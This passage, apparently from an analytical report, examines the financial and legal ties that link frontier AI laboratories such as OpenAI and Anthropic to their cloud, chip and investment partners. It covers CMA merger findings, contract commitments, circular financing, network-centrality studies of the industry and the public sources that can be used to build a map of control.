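Ferguson's distinction between documented contract rights and predictions about their effects on competition is sensible for mapping control. The staff themselves wrote that analysing those effects was beyond the study's scope.

The deals have changed greatly since then. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) gives Anthropic's new minimums from its November filing, and AIStockWire gives OpenAI's commitment.

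| Partnership | Cloud spending reported by January 2025 | Commitment in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | "Billions" | $250 billion, made in October 2025 |
| Amazon and Anthropic | At least $4 billion | At least $110.0 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | At least $3 billion | At least $121.3 billion |

Both laboratories have also added suppliers. Anthropic must now spend at least $44.9 billion with Microsoft, and OpenAI buys computing capacity from Amazon and Oracle. Leaving any one supplier therefore costs far more than it did in 2024, but each supplier alone has less power to stop a laboratory's work.

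### Material influence and control in Britain

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) examined the same partnerships under merger law, which recognises three levels of control. The lowest is material influence, the ability to affect policy that matters to how another company behaves in the market. The next is de facto control, where one company determines another's policy in practice without owning a majority of the votes. The highest is a controlling interest, which normally means more than half of the votes. Reaching any of these levels, or moving from one to the next, can count as a merger. The CMA looks at commercial agreements as well as shares and board seats, so a supply contract can contribute to material influence.

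In November 2024 the CMA found that Google had not acquired material influence over Anthropic. Google's shares carried no votes, and Anthropic also bought computing capacity from Amazon.

The CMA closed the Amazon case two months earlier without deciding whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It lacked jurisdiction because Anthropic's British sales were below the £70 million threshold and the companies' combined share of supply was too small. The outcome is therefore not evidence that Amazon lacked influence.

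In March 2025, the CMA concluded that Microsoft had had material influence over OpenAI since 2019 but had not gained de facto control, so there was no new merger to review. The evidence it considered included Microsoft's role in Sam Altman's return as chief executive in November 2023. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board when the directors dismissed him, but it supplied OpenAI's computing capacity, had a licence to its technology, and offered jobs to Altman and his colleagues. In an interview that the FTC quotes, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, explained why his company could continue without OpenAI: "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data".

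Microsoft's contracts made this threat credible, but they did not decide the outcome alone, because nearly all of OpenAI's employees had also threatened to leave. The CMA also considered that OpenAI had become less reliant on Microsoft for computing by early 2025, so a change in a supply contract helped settle a legal question about control.

The CMA did treat one much smaller deal as a merger. When Microsoft hired most of Inflection's staff and licensed its models in 2024, the CMA decided that Microsoft had in effect acquired the business, though it then cleared the deal. Microsoft had not bought a controlling stake in Inflection, so a map based only on shareholdings would not have shown the transfer.

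On its own, material influence is not control, so a map should record it separately, with the date and the authority that found it.

### Microsoft and OpenAI loosen their terms

Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019. In January 2025 it replaced exclusivity over new capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to give Microsoft the chance to supply it before turning to others. Two further agreements removed most of Microsoft's remaining control over where OpenAI buys computing and sells its models.

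| Matter | After October 2025 | After April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New computing capacity | OpenAI may use any supplier | OpenAI may use any supplier |
| Access to models for software developers | Only Azure, Microsoft's cloud, until AGI | Any cloud, but normally Azure first |
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Until 2032, including models after AGI | Until 2032, but no longer exclusive |
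| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until AGI | Until 2030, up to a cap |

OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Before October 2025, OpenAI's board could decide that the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence would not cover technology from that point on. The board could therefore end some of the most valuable rights held by OpenAI's largest partner. The October agreement gave the decision to an independent panel, and the April agreement stopped tying the revenue payments to AGI.

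Over these two years, Microsoft gave up decision rights but kept most of its financial position. It still has its shares, a capped claim on revenue, the licence and OpenAI's $250 billion commitment to Azure. It is unclear how firm that commitment is, because AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts.

### Anthropic's contracts with its suppliers

Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing are more precise. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic must meet its minimum spending with Amazon, Google and Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". If it spends less with Amazon or Google, it must pay the difference, with some exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach, though it can also cancel capacity that Microsoft never delivers.

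Amazon and Google also provide money to Anthropic on conditions. Amazon bought about $5 billion of shares in 2026 and will provide up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as Anthropic reaches computing capacity milestones under its contracts with Amazon. Google bought about $10 billion of shares and agreed to provide up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030, according to Zinner, or $30 billion, according to Rijo. Some of this money depends on Anthropic's revenue over the previous twelve months. Anthropic says it has exceeded such targets before, but Google may defer its payments if Anthropic misses one.

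An older set of interest-free loans gives Amazon another form of protection. Anthropic still owes $6.2 billion on them because converting that debt into shares would have taken Amazon above its 12% ownership cap, which Amazon can waive. When the loans fall due, Amazon may deduct the debt from what it owes Anthropic under their commercial agreements. For example, if Amazon owed Anthropic $2 billion at that time, it could keep that money and cancel $2 billion of the debt, without waiting for Anthropic to find the cash.

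Broadcom leases computing capacity to Anthropic and may also become its lender. Anthropic has agreed to lease TPU capacity for five years for $125.2 billion, and Broadcom will finance up to $42 billion of it, about a third, according to KSL's *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters article. Anthropic gives Broadcom notes in place of rent and receives no cash from the loan. Rijo reports that the notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during a breach of the agreement. Interest is added to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note left unpaid for five years would grow to $1.56 billion at 9% and $1.90 billion at 13%.

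According to KSL, certain defaults could make much of the lease due immediately and, at the same time, limit Anthropic's use of Broadcom's $42 billion in financing. Anthropic warned investors that Broadcom's two roles create "potential conflicts of interest". But Broadcom also depends on Anthropic, which it expects to be its largest computing customer in 2027.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX are easier for both sides to leave. Zinner reports that Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based capacity through 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once everything is running. After early 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. SpaceX owns xAI, so a competitor will be able to withdraw capacity with a monthly cost of more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Cancelling would cost SpaceX the same $3.1 billion a month unless it found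 another customer or used the chips itself.

Anthropic had committed $895.4 billion to purchases and leases by November, nearly all for computing, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). About $213.8 billion of this was conditional or in contracts that Anthropic or a supplier could terminate. The remaining $681.6 billion is a better measure of the spending Anthropic could not easily avoid.

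### How firm is a deal?

In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced a letter of intent under which Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. A letter of intent is a plan that the parties still have to turn into a contract, and it usually binds them only on side matters such as confidentiality. In November, Nvidia warned its shareholders that it might never reach a final agreement. In early 2026, it committed $30 billion to OpenAI's funding round, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the full $100 billion was probably "not in the cards".

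A map drawn in October 2025 that showed a $100 billion tie would have overstated the later investment more than threefold. At that time, the letter did not bind Nvidia to invest any money. It still belonged on the map as evidence of what the companies intended, but not in any total of Nvidia's funding.

An announcement can describe anything from a hope to a signed contract, so the analyst has to find out what lies behind it.

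| Legal status | Example | Amount to record as binding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter of intent | Nvidia's $100 billion for OpenAI in 2025 | None |
| Signed, with conditions | Amazon's further $15 billion for Anthropic | None until Anthropic meets the conditions; list the maximum separately |
| Signed, with an early exit | Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX | Payments due before the earliest exit |
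| Signed minimum | Anthropic's $110.0 billion with Amazon | The full minimum |
| Completed | Google's purchase of about $10 billion of Anthropic shares | The amount paid |

Announcements can also understate a relationship. *Anthropic IPO Preview* records that in November 2025 Anthropic announced a $30 billion commitment to Azure, with Microsoft to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Less than a year later, Anthropic's minimum commitment to Microsoft was $44.9 billion. For Google, an earlier press report put Anthropic's commitment at $200 billion over five years, while the October filing gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over about seven. Zinner points out that the two figures may not cover the same agreements, so neither necessarily corrects the other.

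A tie is more certain when both companies confirm it, but this is rare. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings for 2026 and found 18 ties, but both sides named only four of them. Akamai, for example, disclosed a contract worth about $11.6 billion, but Anthropic's prospectus does not attribute it to Akamai by name. A tie's absence from one company's filings is only weak evidence that it doesn't exist, because a contract that is very large for a supplier may be too small for its customer to list separately.

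### A worked example of circular financing

Suppose a chip maker buys $10 billion of new shares in a laboratory, and the laboratory spends the money on the chip maker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make.

| Step | Chip maker's cash | Laboratory's cash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip maker buys shares | −$10 billion | +$10 billion |
| Laboratory buys chips | +$10 billion | −$10 billion |
| Chip maker pays its production costs | −$4 billion | 0 |
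| Total | −$4 billion | 0 |

The chip maker reports $10 billion in sales and $6 billion in gross profit, but its cash has fallen by $4 billion. In effect, it has exchanged chips that cost $4 billion for shares priced at $10 billion. No money has yet come from anyone outside the two companies.

If the laboratory uses the chips to earn $15 billion from its own customers, money has come in from outside the two companies and the shares may be worth their price. If the laboratory fails, the chip maker writes off $10 billion of shares. Its earlier $6 billion profit reduces the overall loss to $4 billion, the amount it spent making the chips. The loss is larger if another customer would have paid cash for the same chips. Investors who valued the chip maker expecting such sales to continue could lose much more.

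In practice, these funding loops are only partly circular. The new money that Amazon agreed to provide in 2026 is at most $20 billion, or 18% of Anthropic's $110 billion minimum spending commitment. For Google, the figure is 25% or 33%, depending on whether Zinner or Rijo is right about the conditional funding. Anthropic must find most of the money elsewhere. These percentages may understate the circularity of the first few years, because the funding could arrive well before most of the bills.

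A loop can also pass through a third company. Nvidia invests in Anthropic, Anthropic pays Microsoft for cloud capacity, and Microsoft buys Nvidia chips to provide it. An analyst who looked only at Nvidia's direct contracts with Anthropic would miss the payment that returns to Nvidia through Microsoft.

Sometimes outside lenders provide the money but the supplier keeps part of the risk. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes a new company that will borrow from these lenders, buy Broadcom's chips and lease them to Anthropic. Broadcom will support the chips' residual value, up to the amount owed to the lenders with first claim on the chips. If the customer in a similar deal stopped paying while the lenders with first claim were still owed $5 billion, and the chips sold for $3 billion, the supplier might have to cover the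 missing $2 billion, long after it recorded the sale.

### Vendor finance or fragility?

Makers of cars, aircraft and farm machinery have long lent to buyers who cannot pay the full price at once. These suppliers know better than most banks what the equipment will sell for if they repossess it. AI laboratories are plausible candidates for supplier loans because they must pay for computing capacity before they can sell its use.

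Anthropic's results offer some support for this reading. Zinner reports that the company's computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later. Revenue then rose from $11.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $16.96 billion in the third. The loop could explain this growth only if nearly all of it came from suppliers, but Anthropic's revenue comes largely from businesses that pay for what they use.

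The same customers also make Anthropic vulnerable, because they can leave. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that businesses paying by use provided about 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had $10.8 billion of contracted future revenue in June, while its October filing listed at least $475 billion of committed cloud purchases. About $69.8 billion of its commitments fall due in the year to September 2027, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate. Short-term computing purchases cost $5 billion in the third quarter and helped turn an operating profit of $974 million into a loss of $567 million, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

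The more serious danger is that several sources of money could fail together. If Anthropic's growth slowed sharply, it could miss a revenue target, and Google could defer its funding. If Anthropic then defaulted on its lease, it could also lose access to Broadcom's notes. Its suppliers would have little control over it while it paid its bills, but if it needed more time to pay, they could demand a great deal in return.

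Suppliers would also have reasons to be lenient, since OpenAI and Anthropic account for 89% of the contracts that AIStockWire tracks. Lucent, an American maker of telephone equipment, had promised its customers about $8 billion in financing by 2000. When many young telephone companies failed, it lost both loans and future orders. A supplier with similar exposure may prefer to let a laboratory pay later rather than cut it off and leave its own data centres empty.

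Outsiders cannot calculate how close Anthropic is to missing one of its targets. Rijo found that Anthropic blacked out parts of the published contracts, including the revenue figures that unlock Google's money and the units of capacity that unlock Amazon's.

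## What have network maps of the AI industry found?

Companies black out some terms of their contracts but publicly announce many of the deals. Cen and colleagues used these announcements and news reports about them to map relations between AI organisations from November 2022 to October 2026. Smaller maps by Britain's competition authority and academic researchers focus on partnerships, investments and cloud services.

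### From 36 organisations to 37,472 ties

The search began with 36 organisations that develop or supply AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Nvidia and small firms such as Cartesia. For each organisation and each month, a program ran Google searches with two sets of keywords, one about partnerships and agreements and one about investments, mergers and licences. It used each set to search the whole web, keeping up to 15 results, and three news sites (TechCrunch, VentureBeat and Yahoo Finance), keeping up to 5 results per site, for a maximum of 60 results per organisation per month.

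A language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then read every page twice. For each relation, it recorded the two parties, a one-sentence description and a supporting passage, and later added labels for the relation's type, direction and status. For example, it recorded Amazon as an investor in Anthropic, based on a TechCrunch article from September 2023.

Cen and colleagues first removed people, competitors, public statements, relationships that had ended and anything too unclear to classify from the raw records. This left 100,079 records with 15,406 different names. They then merged names that belong together, such as DeepMind, Alphabet and Google, and dropped organisations that appeared in fewer than three records. Finally, they counted all records from the same month with the same two parties, direction and type as one tie. The finished network has 4,520 organisations and 37,472 ties.

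To test the language model, the team compared 50 random records with their sources. They confirmed 45 and found one error, an investment that the model had marked as proposed although it had already happened. They could not check the other four because two pages had disappeared, one had changed and one was in Russian. One error in 46 is a good result, but a sample this small is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. The team did not check the direction of the ties, which several of the rankings depend on. The test also could not reveal relations that the search had missed.

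### Which company comes first?

Cen and colleagues ranked companies on five measures of centrality, and four different companies came first on at least one. To see how this can happen, suppose a foundry makes chips for a chip designer, the designer sells them to two cloud providers, and both rent capacity to a laboratory.

| Node | Degree | Betweenness | PageRank | SpringRank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
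| Foundry | 1 | 0 | 10% | 1.6 |
| Chip designer | 3 | 3 | 18% | 0.6 |
| Each cloud provider | 2 | 1 | 17% | −0.4 |
| Laboratory | 2 | 0 | 39% | −1.4 |

A node's degree is the number of ties it has. Its betweenness is the number of shortest routes between pairs of other nodes that pass through it. The chip designer has a betweenness of 3 because it lies on the routes from the foundry to each cloud provider and to the laboratory. Each cloud provider has a betweenness of 1, because it lies on one of two equally short routes to the laboratory from both the designer and the foundry, and each of these adds half a point.

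PageRank, which Google's founders invented to rank web pages, gives a high score to nodes that receive ties from other high-scoring nodes:

PR(v) = (1 − d)/n + d Σ PR(u)/k(u)

The sum runs over every node u with a tie to v, k(u) is the number of ties that leave u, n is the number of nodes, and d is usually 0.85. A node without outgoing ties shares its score equally among all nodes. In the example, every path ends at the laboratory, so it has the highest PageRank even though it supplies no other node.

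SpringRank gives each node a level s and tries to place every supplier one level above its customer. It does this by minimising

Σ (s_i − s_j − 1)²

over all ties from i to j. In the example it succeeds completely, and the foundry ends up three levels above the laboratory. If A supplied B, B supplied C, and C supplied A, all three would get the same level.

The fifth measure is the number of organisations a node can reach in one or two steps, following the direction of the ties. The top three by each measure in the real network were as follows.

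| Measure | First | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Degree | Google, 1,345 | Nvidia, 1,163 | Microsoft, 1,031 |
| Betweenness | Google, 0.163 | Nvidia, 0.120 | Microsoft, 0.115 |
| PageRank | OpenAI, 0.051 | Nvidia, 0.044 | Google, 0.044 |
| Reach within two steps | Nvidia, 1,817 | Google, 1,773 | Microsoft, 1,737 |
| SpringRank, supply ties only | TSMC, 1.60 | Groq, 1.41 | Crusoe, 1.25 |

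Google has the most ties because it develops models, rents out computing capacity, designs chips and invests in other companies. OpenAI probably has a high PageRank because it receives so much money, computing capacity and other help from well-connected companies. Nvidia reaches many organisations in two steps because it supplies the cloud providers, which supply nearly everyone else. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures chips for Nvidia and many others, has only 158 supply ties but is near the start of the supply chain. Large buyers, such as the US government, the US military and Uber, are at the bottom of the SpringRank list.

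Some of these leads depend on which ties are counted. When only supply ties count, Google reaches 1,019 organisations in two steps, Amazon 1,018 and Nvidia 1,017. The order also changes with the product supplied. For AI models alone, Together AI and Amazon, which distribute other developers' models as well as their own, have the highest SpringRanks, and Anthropic comes sixth.

The ties also run in inconsistent directions. A supply tie runs from the supplier to the customer, but if the language model labels the relation as one-sided dependence, the tie runs from the user to the company it relies on. So a start-up that builds on an OpenAI model could raise OpenAI's PageRank or have its own raised by OpenAI, depending on the label. OpenAI still ranks first when only supply ties count, so its lead does not depend on this inconsistency, though other companies' ranks might.

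Betweenness is the hardest measure to interpret as power. Suppose A invests in B, and B labels data for C. B connects A to C, but nothing passes from A to C that B could hold back. High betweenness could indicate a chokepoint only if every tie in the network carried the same thing, such as chips.

The search also affects which organisations can rank highly. The 15 organisations with the highest degree were all among the 36 starting points. Google was on that list twice, as Google AI and as DeepMind, so the program ran twice as many searches for it as for Microsoft or OpenAI. TSMC was not on the list and entered the data only through articles about other organisations. The rankings are therefore more useful for comparing the starting organisations with one another than with other organisations.

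### How concentrated are the ties?

To measure concentration, Cen and colleagues kept only established ties between companies and calculated each company's share of them. One of their measures is the Gini coefficient,

G = Σ_i Σ_j |d_i − d_j| / (2n Σ_i d_i),

where d_i is the number of ties of company i and n is the number of companies. It is 0 if all companies have equally many ties and close to 1 if one company has nearly all of them. Another is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the same sum of squared shares as in the airline study. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equally large companies that would give the same index.

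| Ties included | Companies | Gini | Share of the top tenth | 1/HHI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 3,677 | 0.835 | 80% | 51 |
| Investment | 2,020 | 0.780 | 73% | 83 |
| Supply | 1,705 | 0.831 | 79% | 40 |
| Computing and hardware | 740 | 0.881 | 86% | 18 |
| Data | 559 | 0.764 | 71% | 38 |
| Models | 1,204 | 0.873 | 85% | 28 |

Ties in computing and hardware are the most concentrated by every measure, which fits the small number of companies that supply advanced chips. How concentrated the whole network looks depends on the measure. The top tenth of companies have 80% of the ties, but the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) is only 0.02, which would be very low for a market.

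The share of ties held by the top tenth of companies depends heavily on how many small companies the search finds. Suppose ten large companies have 100 ties each and ten small ones have one each. The top tenth is two companies, which have 20% of the ties. If the search then finds 80 more companies with one tie each, the top tenth is ten companies, which have 92%. The large companies still have 100 ties each, and the HHI has fallen from 0.098 to 0.084.

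The choice of starting organisations also produces some concentration by itself. If every article described one deal between a starting organisation and a company outside that group, each tie would have one end at a starting organisation. The starting organisations would then have half of all tie ends, although they make up only about 1% of the companies. The most connected tenth of companies would have more than half, however evenly the rest of the industry was connected. The real effect is smaller because many articles also mention deals between other companies, but nobody has measured it. Researchers could measure it with a null model, by running the same search on an artificial industry in which every company makes equally many deals.

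Cen and colleagues conclude that concentration has risen over time. They found more companies and more ties in nearly every quarter from December 2022 to June 2026. The Gini coefficient and the top tenth's share fell during 2023 and then rose. However, 1/HHI also rose, which indicates less concentration. This combination resembles the example with 80 extra companies. The search found more and more companies with few ties, while the ties of the largest companies became more evenly spread among them. The data therefore do not show that a few companies are pulling away from the rest.

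### Communities and bridges

Cen and colleagues also divided the network into communities, which are groups with many ties inside them and fewer to the outside. Their algorithm, called Louvain, looks for the division with the highest modularity:

modularity = share of ties inside communities − share expected if the ties were random

Modularity measures how much more often ties fall within communities than they would in a random network where each organisation keeps its number of ties. It was 0.416 for the whole network and 0.549 for investments alone, where the same investors and companies appear together repeatedly. The communities are still closely linked, since about 55% of all ties connect organisations in different communities.

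OpenAI is in one community with Microsoft, AMD, Oracle and SoftBank, and Anthropic is in another with Amazon, Salesforce, Palantir and US federal agencies. Google is in a third, even though it owns 13.4% of Anthropic and articles link the two companies in 44 of the 48 months. The communities therefore don't reliably show which companies own stakes in others.

This analysis includes regulation and lawsuits as ties, so its communities are not alliances. The United States is in the same community as DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, probably because of trade restrictions. Anthropic's ties to federal agencies include a joint test of whether a model could contribute to nuclear risks and a legal dispute. The Department of War had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its models be used for mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

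To look for chokepoints, the team counted each organisation's neighbours in other communities. Google had the most, with 574, followed by OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. In computing, Nvidia had 165 and AMD was second with 48. TSMC had 27, one fewer than OpenAI, although both Nvidia and AMD depend on it to make their most advanced chips. Counting neighbours misses TSMC's importance because a supplier with only a few customers can still be a chokepoint if those customers cannot go elsewhere.

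### What a reported tie can prove

A tie in this network means that at least one document reported a relation in a given month. Ties are not weighted by money or votes. Dollar amounts and percentages appear only in the written descriptions, so the analysis counts a multibillion-dollar investment the same as a small one.

A tie is also counted again in each month that journalists mention the relation. Articles reported Microsoft's investment in OpenAI in all 48 months, so it counts as 48 investment ties, although Microsoft did not invest 48 times. The concentration measures include every month's ties, so press coverage as well as new deals increases the weight of famous companies.

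Old reports can also make past arrangements look current. One description in the data, based on an article about 2022, gives Microsoft exclusive access to OpenAI's technology, although the licence is no longer exclusive. Removing relations that an article describes as ended does not solve this, because earlier articles that describe them as current remain in the data.

About 80% of the ties rest on a single document and only 8% on three or more. The quality of the documents matters more than their number. A single document can be excellent evidence if it is a company's own announcement of a signed contract. In February 2026 alone, 31 documents reported Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, but the sums they gave ranged from about $20 billion to $100 billion. Quality also varies widely. A website that sells business-plan templates supplied 151 of the pages, more than Anthropic's own site. The US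 regulator's database of company filings is not among the 25 most common sources, although it holds much of the best evidence on shares and votes.

Cen and colleagues removed people before the analysis, so a director who sits on two boards does not connect the two companies in their network. The language model had recorded people, with a category that includes board service, and the public dataset still contains them. Researchers could therefore put them back, but many directors would still be missing because the searches were for deals and partnerships.

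The data are most useful for finding indirect connections worth investigating. For example, Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Abu Dhabi technology company G42, which was a founding partner of the investment firm MGX, and MGX invested in OpenAI. A list of OpenAI's direct shareholders would show only the last of these links. However, an analyst would need the percentage held at every step to calculate Microsoft's indirect stake, and evidence that Microsoft had a say in MGX's decisions to show influence. Similarly, the network can show a loop of circular financing but not how much money went round it.

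### Maps that start from the largest companies

Britain's CMA mapped a narrower subject, partnerships involving Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, Apple or Nvidia. Its short paper *AI Foundation Models* (2024) describes an "interconnected web" of more than 90 of them. The longer *AI Foundation Models technical update report* (2024) says the map goes back to 2019 and uses only public sources. The CMA counted a relationship as a partnership if either company had publicly called it a partnership or collaboration. It also counted cash investments, but it did not treat free computing capacity as an investment.

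Most of the partnerships did not appear to involve a stake of 50% or more. The large companies often shared a partner. Google and Nvidia both invested in the video company Runway, for example, and Microsoft and Nvidia both invested in Inflection. The CMA sorted the partnerships by what they provided, such as computing capacity, data, money or a place to sell models.

These categories are a poor guide to control. The *AI Foundation Models technical update report* puts Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Google's with Anthropic in the same category, as sources of computing capacity. Yet in later merger reviews, the CMA found material influence only in Microsoft's case.

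In *AI Foundation Models*, the CMA said some partnerships would worry it more than others, including those where one party already has power over a scarce input or a market in which the models are sold, where the models are highly capable, or where one party gains influence over the other's development work. It also acknowledged that independent developers may need such partnerships to succeed. The count of 90 does not distinguish helpful arrangements from harmful ones.

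Academic work on investment goes back further and includes many smaller companies. Rikap (2023), in *Intellectual monopolies as a new pattern of innovation and technological regime*, asks how large companies can stay dominant in industries where small firms constantly appear and disappear. She argues that an "intellectual monopoly" organises a wider innovation system around itself, and finds evidence for this in pharmaceuticals and information technology.

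According to investment records from the database Crunchbase, Microsoft had invested in 392 companies with no more than five investors, Tencent in 175, Alibaba in 154, Amazon in 81 and Nvidia in 20. Of the 1,203 companies with staff figures that received money from these and similarly large companies, 985 had 100 employees or fewer. The counts are not limited to AI and do not show the size of any stake. Each investor may have more influence than usual when there are so few, but a founder could still hold nearly all the votes.

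Many of these investments may be minor. *Funding the AI Cloud*, a study by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined investments by Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft between 2011 and 2024. It found that 42% went through accelerators or incubators, programmes that give young companies training, contacts and often a little money. The other 58% ranged from convertible loans to outright purchases of companies, which give the investor very different amounts of control. CSET suggests that an investment could also lead a start-up to use the investor's cloud services, so the investor gains a long-term customer as well as a stake.

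An older CSET study shows that corporations can look more or less dominant depending on what researchers count. It found that 71% of the top American AI start-ups had at least one corporate investor, but that corporations were only 16% of all investors in those start-ups.

*Big AI* (2024), by van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari, is mainly about dependence on the cloud. They studied the partnerships, acquisitions and investments of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alongside a detailed inventory of the products on their cloud platforms. They argue that the platforms now offer every layer of AI, from computing capacity through models to finished applications, and that AI has come to depend on the companies that own them. Unlike a list of deals, the inventory shows how a customer who comes for one service can end up using several others from the same supplier. But it describes what the platforms sell,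 so it cannot show how quickly a particular laboratory could leave.

### Where the maps agree

| Map | Data | Ties | Main finding |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cen and colleagues | Over 13,000 web documents, 2022–2026 | Supply, investment, partnership, regulation and others | Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most ties; chip makers are furthest upstream |
| CMA, *AI Foundation Models technical update report* | Public sources, 2019–2024 | Partnerships and investments of six companies | More than 90 partnerships, mostly without a majority stake |
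| Rikap | Pharmaceutical and technology companies | Investment and innovation | Large companies stay dominant while small ones come and go |
| CSET | Deals of three companies, 2011–2024 | Investments and acquisitions | 42% went through accelerators or incubators |
| Van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari | Deals and cloud products of three companies | Investment, partnership and use of cloud services | AI depends on a few cloud platforms |

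The maps consistently show a small group of large technology companies playing several roles at once. Google, for instance, sells computing capacity to other developers, invests in them, distributes their models and competes with them. Most of these ties leave the smaller company legally independent, so a search for majority stakes alone would miss them.

This agreement is weaker evidence than five separate discoveries would be. The CMA, CSET, and van der Vlist and colleagues chose the large companies in advance, and Cen and colleagues included them among their starting points, so none of these studies could have found that the most important company was one nobody had thought to search for. OpenAI's and Anthropic's contracts independently support the general picture, since they show how much both laboratories buy from the same few suppliers.

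None of the maps shows who can make or block a particular decision at a frontier AI developer. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect four of the company's seven directors. If the trust's only tie is to Anthropic, it has a degree of 1 and a betweenness of zero, because a node with one neighbour cannot lie between two others. By either measure, the trust would rank below a software company that had announced partnerships with both Anthropic and OpenAI, even if that company had no say over either.

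## How can a map of control be built and tested?

A small team can avoid overlooking holders like Anthropic's trust by starting from one decision and looking for everyone who can make or block it.

### From a decision to a list of ties

Testing a map of control requires a more specific question than "Who controls Anthropic?", which is too vague to check against evidence. One example is "Who could have stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 to its customers in June 2026?" That question has a definite answer, which turned out to include the US Commerce Department.

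Next, the team writes a rule for who belongs on the map. For a release decision, the rule might include everyone who can appoint a director or dismiss the chief executive, every supplier of more than 10% of the computing capacity, and every public body that can forbid the release. Writing the rule before the search keeps the team from adding only the names it already suspects.

The team then matches each name to a legal entity, preferably by its official registration number, because a well-known name often covers several companies. In 2023, "OpenAI" could mean a nonprofit, the company through which the nonprofit exercised control, or an operating company in which Microsoft had an economic interest. A map with one node called OpenAI would have wrongly shown Microsoft as part-owner of the nonprofit, which has no owners and whose board could dismiss Sam Altman.

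Each tie gets its own record. Here are three from the dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War.

| Tie | Layer | Dates | Legal status | Type of source | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Department buys AI services from Anthropic | Contracts | From July 2025; end unclear | Signed, up to $200 million over two years | Court order | High for the start, low for the end |
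| Department labels Anthropic a supply chain risk | Regulation | Announced 27 February 2026, formal from 3 March | In force under one law, under appeal | Court records | High |
| Palantir uses Claude in a military system | Supply | Ended by October 2026 | Terms not public | Press report | Medium |

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the start and size of the first tie, but its end date is unclear. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, a summary of a related case, reports that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after giving formal notice in March. But the government later argued in court that it had not yet terminated Anthropic's federal contracts. Both could be true if the department restored the contracts after a judge temporarily blocked its measures,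 so the record should leave the end date open.

The second tie needs two dates because some news reports correctly date the label to February and others correctly date it to March. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) is the source for the third. The legal status column uses the same grades applied earlier to supplier contracts, from a letter of intent to a completed payment.

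The team keeps the layers in separate tables because averaging them ranked the trust last in the example of the invented laboratory. Finally, the team publishes the records, the boundary rule and archived copies of the sources, and invites the companies and people on the map to correct it. Each correction should show the old value, the new value and the reason for the change, so that readers can see whether the errors all favoured the same conclusion.

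### What each source leaves out

| Source | What it provides | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Securities filings | Directors, large shareholders, major contracts | Most private companies; blacked-out terms |
| Large-holder disclosures | Holders of more than 5% of a listed company's voting shares | Non-voting shares; smaller stakes |
| Fund disclosures | Holdings of large managers and mutual funds | The clients behind the money; recent trades |
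| Company registers | Directors and, in some countries, shareholders | Shareholders, in Delaware |
| Beneficial ownership registers | The people behind a company | Most stakes of 25% or less; often closed to the public |
| Commercial databases | Many countries in one format | How the provider filled gaps and matched names |
| Court records | Private agreements, messages, testimony | Companies that nobody sues; sealed documents |
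| Press reports | Early news of deals and disputes | Exact terms; often the source's identity |

In the United States, an investor who passes 5% of a listed company's voting shares must disclose the stake. Investors who want to influence the company file a longer form than passive investors do, so the choice of form is evidence of intent. Amazon's non-voting stake in Anthropic does not have to be disclosed this way, however large it is.

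Managers with more than $100 million in certain listed securities must also report them every quarter, within 45 days of the quarter's end. These reports do not cover private companies, but mutual funds list their private holdings, with their own estimates of the shares' value. Mutual fund disclosures are therefore one of the few regular public sources on who owns shares in a private developer.

Beneficial ownership registers are meant to reveal the people behind chains of companies, but legal changes have made them much less useful. The US register was never open to the public, and in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all American companies from reporting to it. In 2022 the European Union's highest court struck down general public access to the member states' registers. A later directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, including journalists and researchers who work on financial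 crime, but someone studying corporate power might not qualify.

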